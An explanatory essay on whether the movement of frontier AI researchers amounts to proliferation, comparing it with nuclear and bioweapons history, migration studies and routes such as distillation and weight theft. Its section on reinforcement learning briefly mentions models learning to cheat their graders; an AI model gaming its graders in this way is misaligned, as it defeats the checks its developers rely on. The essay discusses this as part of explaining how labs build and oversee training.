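# The migration of frontier AI researchers as a proliferation and safety problem

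## Why would the movement of AI researchers count as proliferation?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The researchers and engineers who do that work are employed by a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, and they change jobs often. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, companies or groups. The word comes from nuclear policy, where it has long covered people as well as bombs and uranium. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, governments set up science centers, most notably the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, to pay weapons experts for civilian research, hoping they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Whether AI researchers belong in the same category depends on what they know, how that knowledge spreads, and whether a concept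 from nuclear policy fits a commercial technology.

### What the researchers know

Building a frontier model is largely experimental work. Before committing to a large training run, which can take months, researchers test changes to the model's design, data or training procedure on a small scale. They check whether the gains survive on a larger scale and discard much of what they try. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, most of the computing budget at AI labs goes to experiments. A lab's staff therefore know a great deal about what failed, knowledge that rarely appears in published papers.

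Part of this knowledge consists of algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods and experimental results that make training a model cheaper or better. A lab can write these down and restrict access to them. Tacit knowledge is harder to guard. People learn it by doing and by working beside others, and documents do not fully convey it. Examples would be knowing early that a training run is going wrong, or knowing which of ten plausible ideas deserves the chips. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of how AI investment in one firm affects others, describes AI expertise as often tacit and says that workers typically acquire it through experience in high-capability environments. When such a worker leaves, the next employer gets some of that expertise. Economists call this "learning by hiring", and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*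 (2026) cites direct evidence for it from the hiring of engineers. Nondisclosure agreements and trade-secret law can stop a researcher from revealing a particular fact, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out, but the researcher still takes general skill to the next job.

Counts of the people who hold such knowledge are rough. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, estimates that perhaps a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale. Company headcounts are far larger but less useful, because they cover every role. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), but Epoch AI found that sales and related work was the top hiring category at both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.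 The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a better guide to scale. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, counted 223 authors on the DeepSeek papers it examined. A dozen developers of that size would have about 2,700 researchers, so "a few thousand" is a fair working figure for the field, with a much smaller group at its center.

Employers pay AI researchers as if they were hard to replace. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that compensation at Anthropic averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, including sales staff. Meta offered one researcher, Andrew Tulloch, a package worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025). These sums are weaker evidence of scarcity than they seem.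 Axios traces them to a belief among AI's leaders that they are racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that the winner will dominate the world. Anyone who believes that will pay a fortune for even a slight edge. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that scientific institutions should build collaborative, mission-driven structures instead of chasing top talent with such pay.

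### Capability and caution

A researcher's move can raise two separate worries. One is that capability will spread to an organization that previously could not build a dangerous system. The other concerns safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats risk when safety takes time or money. A company that loses its most careful people may test its next model less thoroughly, and the company that hires them may test more. Either can happen even if the number of organizations able to build the model stays the same.

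Anthropic's origin shows how the same move can count as both proliferation and a gain for caution. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually joined him at the new company, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. The founders made it a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets the board weigh a social mission against profit, and gave safety a prominent place in that mission. Someone who cares mainly about caution might count the move as a gain, at least for the new company. It was also proliferation by the plain definition, because it added a frontier developer. Neither assessment includes the effect on caution at OpenAI, which lost those people.

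Turnover also does harm that has little to do with where researchers go. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) observes that research programs depend on trust and long-lasting teams. Frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain, and this presumably applies to safety teams too.

### Three kinds of movement

Governments notice movement across borders before other kinds. Brain drain is the lasting loss of skilled people to another country. Brain circulation is their repeated movement between countries, with knowledge flowing both ways, and it often involves returnees (researchers who trained or worked abroad and then went home). The United States has gained a great deal from the inflow of researchers. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) describe American strength in AI as built on Chinese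 talent. Stanford HAI's study of DeepSeek looks at the opposite flow, which it calls "reverse brain drain" and treats as a key mechanism for strategic knowledge transfer. For proliferation, the direction of a move matters less than what the person learned before leaving. A senior engineer who returns home after five years in a frontier lab may take much more frontier know-how across the border than a student who emigrates.

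Researchers at the very top probably change employers more often. Axios reported that in July 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced her departure the same month and was reportedly rejoining OpenAI. Axios describes the leading companies as a tightly connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool. OpenAI's staff now includes over 400 people who used to work at Apple, and Apple has taken the company to court. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. Immigration law has no bearing on moves between employers in the same country.

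Know-how can also spread without the researcher moving. A scientist in California may supervise a doctoral student overseas, work remotely for a foreign start-up, or write a paper with colleagues in three countries. Epoch AI also lists gossip between researchers and reconstruction from public information. Its best example of reconstruction is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. A policy that covers only visas and job changes will miss these transfers, many of which are a normal part of university work.

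### Nonproliferation and racing

Nonproliferation policy is meant to limit how many actors gain a dangerous capability and how soon. Racing means trying to be ahead of rivals, regardless of how fast the capability advances or spreads overall. People confuse the two partly because both can lead a government to care where AI researchers live.

Suppose the United States offers fast visas to machine-learning researchers from friendly countries where nobody is building frontier models. American labs gain staff and speed up, and the American lead grows. This may work very well as a racing policy, but it does nothing for nonproliferation, because it doesn't slow any state, company or group that was on its way to a dangerous capability. If a few of the newcomers later leave to found their own company, the number of frontier developers goes up. The world may also reach the dangerous capability sooner.

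The clearest advocates of AI nonproliferation treat immigration as a separate issue. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping weaponizable AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, much as states track fissile material; securing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model; and building safeguards against misuse into AI systems. "Facilitate Immigration for AI Scientists" appears in a different chapter, on competitiveness, alongside domestic chip manufacturing. They argue there for attracting scientists on grounds of national strength. Their nonproliferation proposals do take some account of people, since they list insider threats among the problems of information security.

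In practice, policies seldom have such clear aims. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of American controls on chip exports. She said officials who agreed on little except hostility to China could all support a measure that would hurt China, without settling its purpose. Talent policy is prone to the same vagueness. One rough test of whether an aim is nonproliferation or competitive advantage is whether a rival could share it. American and Chinese participants in unofficial talks run by Brookings and Tsinghua University have written essays on whether their governments could coordinate against AI misuse by non-state actors. Preventing such misuse is a nonproliferation aim that both governments could share, unlike the aim of being ahead of the other.

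### Does "nonproliferation" suit AI at all?

Many people who work on AI policy think the nuclear vocabulary is a mistake, most often because AI has no equivalent of the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. A group of states that controls those materials can decide who gets them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear regime an export cartel and argues that AI has no input to build one around. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Technical knowledge, unlike uranium, can be copied without limit. The commentary also argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI's usefulness is a matter of degree.

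Civil and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and inspectors can look for those two processes. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, find nothing comparable in AI, where a system that helps chemists design a drug might also help someone make a neurotoxin. They also stress how commercial the field is. In 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. They note that large movements of reactors, centrifuges and nuclear scientists across borders are relatively easy to notice. An AI researcher who changes country or employer is harder to notice in a large and busy labor market.

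Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also raise a political objection in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026. They argue that AI nonproliferation would erode constantly and that governments would respond with ever heavier controls. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop, and one measure they mention is restricting the movement of frontier AI researchers between countries. They would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks.

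The reply is that AI's inputs are still scarce at the frontier, though less so than plutonium. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, as AI Frontiers itself concedes. Few organizations can match the computing capacity of the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, and thinks Anthropic probably had over a million at the end of 2025.

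Expertise is also scarce. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, compares AI experts to nuclear scientists because they are few and have great military value, though most AI experts work for private employers. He reasons that the United States might have delayed DeepSeek by making it harder for about 50 of the company's roughly 200 researchers, those who had spent time at American academic institutions, to return to China. He offers this as an illustration and explicitly does not endorse it. The inference is also shaky, because time at an American university is not the same as experience in a frontier lab, and the other 150 researchers would still have been at work. Epoch AI doubts that spillovers of know-how can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, partly because researchers and ideas also flow toward the labs that already have the most.

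*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner's reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, is the most useful guide to this dispute because it separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a frontier policy involves monitoring only a few large organizations. But the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. Toner compares keeping a fixed capability, such as help with making a pathogen, out of everyone's hands forever to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium. Eventually, anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under suspicion because of the traces in the soil. Toner does accept limited efforts to delay the spread, because the delay is an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders can prepare.

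Under this distinction, the nuclear comparison only partly holds for researchers. Scarce experts affect who can build a frontier model, but they matter much less to who can use a dangerous capability once a developer has released it in an open-weight model, which anyone, including a terrorist group, can download without recruiting a researcher. Researchers' movements still matter to some extent, because the more organizations can build such models, the greater the chance that one of them will release the weights. But those movements are only one influence on when a capability becomes openly available, and the delay is short. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page put the best open-weight model 6–7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities.

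Even a few months' delay could help if defenders used the time. But talent policy should not be expected to deny AI to other states for decades, even though the nuclear term "proliferation" tends to suggest that it could. The scarcity of experts may also be temporary. Some researchers told Axios that they fear losing their bargaining power as AI systems do more of the work of developing new models.

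## How much know-how travels with experts?

Governments have been trying to copy one another's nuclear weapons since 1945, sometimes with the plans in hand, and historians can follow several of those attempts in detail. Economists have studied how scientific fields change when foreign researchers join them or go home. Neither record is about AI, but together they give a rough idea of how much a moving expert adds to what is in the documents, and of what the destination must already have in place.

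### Copying the bomb

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued, contrary to common belief, that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. In their essay, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they accepted that the physics in textbooks would survive. But building a working bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which fades without practice and is lost when the people who have it die without training successors. If a country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, they argued, it would still have the drawings but would have to go through something like the original invention again.

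When the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos opened in 1943, the idea of an atomic bomb was essentially complete, and the physicist Robert Serber could explain it to new recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought putting the bomb together would be easy once somebody had made the plutonium. The first plans provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Many worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, such as casting high explosive to an exact shape without cracks or bubbles.

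Nuclear weapons design still depended on the designers' judgment after decades of calculation and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories, who by then had computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers regarded these programs as approximations and thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive yield came within 25 percent of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the whole United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and had given up. Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress their own judgment. But the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit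 knowledge, and the laboratories' computer specialists did not argue that the programs were enough.

Other countries' attempts to copy the bomb bear most directly on migration. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium bomb the United States would soon test. Soviet designers decided to copy it. They needed four years, a little more time than the Americans had spent on the original. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

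More than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they helped Britain compile a manual from memory. They knew the bomb's components and principles very well, but none knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. The first plans for a postwar atomic research establishment called for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The British bomb took five years, and its final design differed from the one its makers had meant to copy.

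These two cases are some evidence against the view that experts are the main channel of proliferation. The Soviet Union took four years with documents but no people, while Britain took five with a team of insiders. Stalin gave the work top priority, whereas the British project struggled to get skilled staff released by other parts of government. The insiders may still have helped, but the comparison suggests that money and priority can matter more than a couple of dozen experienced people. China built a bomb without anyone who had worked directly on weapons design in an earlier program. Two Soviet designers visited, but their Chinese counterparts remembered them as "mute monks" who would read but not speak. The first Chinese test succeeded in 1964, roughly nine years after the program began.

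The need for tacit knowledge slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it, an effect MacKenzie and Spinardi compare to friction. They also list weaknesses in their argument. Nearly every country had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Each successful test showed other governments that a weapon was possible. Engineers can learn some of the relevant skills in civil nuclear power or conventional explosives work. And three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the Americans, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters less once a program has its first weapon.

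A group content with a crude and unreliable device might also need much less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained the nuclear material could build such a device. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which said the group would need people with practical experience in several specialties. The disagreement remains unresolved because no one is known to have tried. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might put a crude bomb together reasonably quickly.

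Technology that makes old skills unnecessary also challenges MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis. A modern weapons program can buy computers and machine tools that earlier ones had to do without. Iraq tried this on a large scale. By 1991 it had a sizable technical workforce and had bought specialized furnaces, presses and cameras from Western companies, along with software useful in weapons work. After about fifteen years, it still had no bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this to a lack of skilled personnel, though Israel had also bombed the reactor that Iraq was probably relying on for plutonium.

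### Why bioweapons programs failed with experts on the payroll

Biological weapons involve living organisms, which change, die and respond to small differences in handling, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, found that money, recipes and equipment were not enough to produce a militarily useful weapon, because much of the skill lay in the staff's accumulated experience.

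Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), who has interviewed many veterans of the Soviet and American bioweapons programs, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that having experts is not enough, because the outcome also depends on how a program organizes and manages them. Her 2014 book of the same title compares the programs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book from several angles and includes her reply.

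The American biological weapons program had complete facilities for research, production and testing, but after almost three decades it had not produced a weapon that suited the military. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames weak coordination, repeated reorganization and low priority. The Soviet program was much larger and had started some twenty years earlier, yet by the 1960s it had achieved only similar results. After the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned such work, the Soviet government expanded the program in secret. Secrecy kept its teams apart, political officials interfered, and some staff faked results. The program failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents despite two decades of well-funded work.

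Smaller programs did worse. Iraq replaced professional scientists with loyal members of the ruling party. South Africa's scientists were completely free from political control, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley the program's director used that freedom to enrich himself. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. The two superpowers also had long delays and repeated failures when they shifted development or production between their own sites. If know-how can get lost between two laboratories under the same government, a foreign employer cannot be sure of getting all of it from one recruit.

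Ordinary science offers a parallel. In 2012 *Science* published an eight-page paper on a modified bird flu virus, and many people feared that terrorists could follow it like a recipe. The experiment behind it had taken ten years to prepare and four more to carry out, with a large team working in one place.

The reviewers in Eden and colleagues admire the book but find gaps in it. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, objects that it never clearly defines success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans thinks it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the town. A program can disappoint its generals and still be capable of killing large numbers of people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an effective weapon must include a means of delivery that produces mass casualties, and that by this standard the United States and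 the Soviet Union succeeded but the other three did not. Hymans also wonders how the Soviet program achieved anything when it was so badly run. She answers that some facility directors and political figures managed to work around the system.

Newer technology may also have weakened her conclusions. Lynn Eden, who introduces the roundtable, asks whether they will hold for CRISPR, the gene-editing method that scientists announced as the book was nearing completion. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a sympathetic reader's summary, disagrees mainly with the book's opposition to restrictions on publishing research and its optimism that future biotechnology won't drastically lower the barriers. The book's five histories make a good case that organization matters, but each involves too many causes to show how much any single one contributed, or how much difference one more expert would have made.

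### What A. Q. Khan took home

The usual counterexample is Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In 1972 he went to work for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope needed for a bomb. Khan helped translate documents on a German centrifuge and had access to the enrichment plant at Almelo. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with copied designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers. By the first half of the 1980s, the plant he ran at Kahuta was producing highly enriched uranium.

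The designs and contacts Khan brought seem to have contributed much more than his own know-how, though the exact shares can't be determined. He knew a good deal about metals, and his years in the Netherlands had shown him what a working centrifuge program looked like. But he had not run an enrichment plant, and the engineers at Kahuta had to learn by trial and error how to make large numbers of centrifuges work together. The supplier list saved them from making everything themselves. European companies sold Pakistan specialized steel, valves and other equipment at a time when export controls still missed many components.

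Pakistan's experience with the bomb itself was different. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a tested weapon. One official remarked that having the design didn't guarantee success on the first try. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that Pakistan still took several years to master the explosive system that sets off the bomb.

Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya received centrifuge parts and bomb drawings, but had very little working when it gave up its program in 2003. Eden mentions research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer on the failures of Iraq and Libya, where scientists were too frightened of their dictators to give realistic timelines. Khan's career disproves the strong claim that designs are useless without a team of veterans. But the same kind of package that worked in Pakistan did little for Libya,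 so much of the difference must have come from the recipient's own engineers and managers.

### Scientists who fled or emigrated

Weapons histories have no control group, but economists who study migration try to find one, because talented people often move to places that are already doing well and a simple comparison would credit them with growth that would have happened anyway. Even careful studies of recent immigration to the United States have had different results. One compared states and suggested that college-educated immigrants encourage patenting by natives, while another compared cities and found no significant effect.

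Nazi persecution is closer to an experiment. In April 1933 the German government ordered the dismissal of civil servants who were not of "Aryan descent," including university professors. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, traced all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. Ninety-three lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. The researchers counted American inventors' patents in 166 classes of technology. Émigré chemists had patents in 60 of these classes. The other 106, which served as the comparison group, had patents by other German chemists but none by émigrés. After 1933, patenting by American inventors grew 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes than in the others.

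The émigrés might still have chosen fields that were about to grow quickly in America. To address this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them could have chosen a field in anticipation of a forced move to America. The estimate rose to 71 percent, which fits other evidence that anti-Semitism had kept some émigrés out of the most promising fields. The estimates fell most when the researchers allowed for each class's earlier trend, so some of the growth may already have been under way. Even so, a causal reading is easier to defend here than in the other migration studies.

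The émigrés had this effect by drawing new people into their fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. American chemists already active in these fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s, and the co-inventors' own collaborators patented more too. Only 13 of the émigrés ever took out American patents. But they arrived in a country with a large chemical industry and many universities, and the know-how took years to spread.

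The end of the Soviet Union sent another wave of scientists to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians in fields where the Soviet arrivals were active with those in other fields. The first group published less after the Soviets came. Moser and colleagues suggest that the newcomers were competing for journal space and other resources that could not grow quickly. Because the Soviet borders opened suddenly, this is also a fairly strong causal design, but it measures publication rather than learning. Americans may have learned a great deal of Soviet mathematics while losing jobs and journal pages to the newcomers.

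Ina Ganguli came closer to measuring the learning. In *Immigration and Ideas* (2015), she matched papers that emigrants had written in the Soviet era with similar papers by other Soviet scientists. After the emigrants moved to the United States, American citations to their old papers rose relative to citations to the matched papers. The effect was strongest for influential papers and for work that Americans could already have read before the move, so publication alone had evidently not been enough for Americans to use the ideas. The matching makes it plausible that emigration caused the relative increase, though emigrants chose to leave and may have differed from those who stayed. The citations also don't show whether Americans could reproduce the work.

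Knowledge also flows back to the places experts leave. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Ajay Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale (2006) studied how often people in inventors' former locations cited the patents those inventors produced after moving. Using patents matched by technology and date as a benchmark, they estimated that the flow to the old location was about 50 percent greater than if the inventor had never lived there. This is a careful correlation, and the likely explanation is that former colleagues stay in touch. The result is mildly reassuring for a government worried about losing its experts, but less so for one worried about proliferation, since a foreign researcher who stays may still be passing ideas home.

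However, Waldinger's separate research on the German universities found that departments that dismissed scientists suffered large and lasting declines in output. This was mainly because they hired weaker scientists afterward, rather than because the remaining staff lost their colleagues' help.

### Returnees to China

The best recent numbers on returnees come from a working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou (2026). *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research center on China's economy, summarizes it. The economists used more than 600,000 papers published between 2003 and 2022 in highly selective journals in chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science. They counted as a returnee any scientist with an ethnically Chinese name whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution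 to one in China. The yearly number rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees came from the United States.

To see what returnees add, the study followed scientists in China who already had coauthors abroad and then wrote their first paper with a returnee. Their citation-based quality score rose by about 8 percent in that year and was about 15 percent higher three years later. Because these scientists already worked with foreigners, the gain probably does not come only from international collaboration. But returnees may choose to work with scientists whose careers are already advancing quickly, and this design cannot fully rule that out.

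The study also looked at scientists who had never written with a returnee or a foreign coauthor. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a 17 percent higher quality score for these scientists. This correlation is surprisingly large. The economists accounted for how strong each institution already was, but an institution that is improving for other reasons will also attract returnees. The benefits were concentrated in chemistry and physics, with weak or no effects in the life sciences.

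Other evidence suggests a smaller role for returnees. Tian, in *Brain circulation, diaspora and scientific progress*, combined scientists' biographies with their publication records and found that returnees with Chinese degrees, not those with foreign degrees, drove the growth of Chinese research. This suggests that Chinese universities contributed more than is usually assumed. A study covered by Udesky (2026), in *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad*, found that this number is falling and that most of the country's leading researchers have spent their whole careers in China. China can also learn from scientists who never return. Tian found large benefits from collaboration with Chinese scientists overseas, and Hannas, Chang and Chou, in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, suggest that a prominent scientist's return may not be in China's best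 interest, because China has other ways to draw on people working abroad.

### When does a mover transfer capability?

No researcher has varied the circumstances of an expert's move one at a time, so identifying the conditions for a successful transfer of know-how takes judgment. But the evidence from different cases is reasonably consistent.

A team usually carries more know-how than a lone expert. Linda Argote and Paul Ingram, whose work on organizations Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on, locate much of a group's knowledge in who does which tasks with which tools. Someone who moves alone leaves most of that behind. Britain's Los Alamos veterans were a sizable group but still had gaps in their knowledge, because their jobs there had not covered every part of the work. Khan and the émigré chemists show that a few people can matter a lot, but Khan had designs and suppliers, and the chemists had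 decades to train others.

A lack of equipment or materials can delay a program that has the skills, and having them can sometimes make up for skills it lacks. Pakistan, for example, bought parts that it could not yet make. Money and political backing matter because a program has to learn much of the missing know-how by trial and error, which is expensive. The Soviet Union already had the design of a bomb and could afford to repeat the calculations and experiments behind it. A poorer program might have given up or taken many more years.

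The organization that receives the expert also needs people who know enough to understand what the expert tells them, and managers who let them use it. The American chemical industry had both. Iraq's bioweapons program drove out many of the people who could have learned, and Soviet secrecy kept discoveries in one laboratory from reaching others. The uneven gains from Chinese returnees may have a similar cause. Ru and colleagues suggest that some research environments use returnees' expertise better than others, but they did not test this.

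Know-how takes time to transfer, even under good conditions. The gains from working with a Chinese returnee nearly doubled over three years, and the émigré chemists' influence lasted for decades. A recruit who leaves after a few months has probably given the new employer some facts and contacts but much less skill.

By these standards, an engineer who moves from one leading AI developer to another is close to the ideal case, since the new employer already has the computing power, the money and colleagues who do similar work. The same engineer would probably transfer much less to a group with none of these. Hiring such an engineer may therefore narrow the gap between two organizations near the frontier but still leave a distant one far behind.

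## How much does frontier AI depend on its researchers?

An engineer who changes labs brings something new only if the new employer could not have got it from a paper, a supplier or a downloaded model. Much of what goes into a frontier model is available that way, but some of the work is still hard to learn without the people who did it.

### What a lab needs to train a model

Anyone can collect training text from the public web, and publishers and specialist contractors will sell more. But labs keep their data recipes secret, including how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose they use, which documents they filter out, and the order in which they train on the rest. The only reliable way to compare two recipes is to train models on both, so a good one takes many experiments to find. Even developers who release their weights usually describe their data only in broad categories. A rival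 can't simply work out the recipe from the finished model, but a member of the data team knows at least part of it.

Labs have fewer secrets about architecture, the arrangement of computations inside the model. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its architecture, because the model won't run without it. The leading American companies don't disclose their changes to the transformer, but other developers can compete using published designs. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI built its Kimi K2 model on a design close to one DeepSeek had already released.

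A large training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and some of them will fail. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. Training can also become unstable, with the model's error suddenly jumping for no obvious reason. Developers have published remedies for both problems, and software catches many faults. But somebody still has to decide whether to wait, skip some data or go back to an earlier saved version and lose a day's work, and few people have made that decision on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

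Labs then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the result, and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. The basic algorithms are public, and DeepSeek described its version in detail when it released the R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Building large numbers of tasks with graders that the model can't fool is harder, though contractors sell some. Knowing which tasks improve a model's general ability, and noticing early that a model has learned to cheat, depends much more on experience and unpublished results.

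A lab can buy most of its infrastructure. It can buy or rent chips, and much of the software for spreading a training run across them is free. But labs also write a good deal of private code on top of that software, and they need engineers who can get more work out of each chip.

Failed experiments are the part of a lab's work that outsiders see least. DeepSeek's R1 paper is a small exception, since it describes two approaches that the company tried without success. But DeepSeek's famous figure of about $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model explicitly excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. A newcomer would have to pay to repeat much of that work. A thief might find the failures in the lab's logs, but a researcher who has been there for years remembers the important ones and often has a good idea of why they happened.

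### How a secret leaves without a file

Algorithmic secrets can come from any part of this work, and they are usually much smaller than model weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte, and copying that much out of a company's network may set off an alarm. An algorithmic secret can be a single sentence, such as that one filter helps, that another stops helping above a certain scale, or that a fashionable idea is a dead end. An employee who leaves without taking any files still knows these secrets.

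Suppose a lab has ten plausible ideas, only one of which works at scale, and each takes a week to test properly. If the lab tests them in random order, it will find the good one after five and a half weeks on average. A new colleague who remembers from her last job which one works can cut that to one week. Even if she never names it and is merely unenthusiastic about the other nine, the lab saves nearly as much time, and a lawyer would struggle to distinguish her reaction from ordinary good judgment.

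A departing researcher can take only part of a lab's knowledge, however. Large labs divide the work, so they may know one part intimately and the rest only secondhand, much like the British scientists who returned from Los Alamos. Secrets also lose value over time. A technique that cut the computing power needed for last year's model by a tenth may not help with this year's, or competitors may have already found it.

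### The other routes

Recruitment competes with several other ways of acquiring capability, and each leaves the recipient short of something different.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Methods and selected results | Practical details and most failures |
| Open-weight models | A working model and its architecture | The data and the training process |
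| Distillation | Some skills of a stronger model | The methods that produced those skills |
| Theft of weights | A copy of a closed model | The ability to build its successor |
| Theft of code or logs | Methods, settings, perhaps the failures | Practice in using them |
| Independent discovery | A method the lab fully understands | The time and chips spent on the search |
| Recruitment | Skill, judgment and remembered results | Whatever the recruit didn't work on |

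Several routes can contribute to the same model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, and hid both the training method and the model's full reasoning. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind the first proprietary model to reach its score, and o1-preview came out exactly 130 days before R1. DeepSeek mainly describes an independent discovery, that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could produce this kind of reasoning.

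Officials in Washington suspected copying. According to Just Security, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Microsoft researchers had also seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface in 2024. About a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers had spent time at American institutions. All of these explanations could be partly true, and nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much each contributed.

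Independent discovery is easy to underrate, because a company that loses a secret tends to look for a culprit. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American academics invented it independently within a few years. Each new AI product also shows competitors what is possible, much as the first nuclear tests did.

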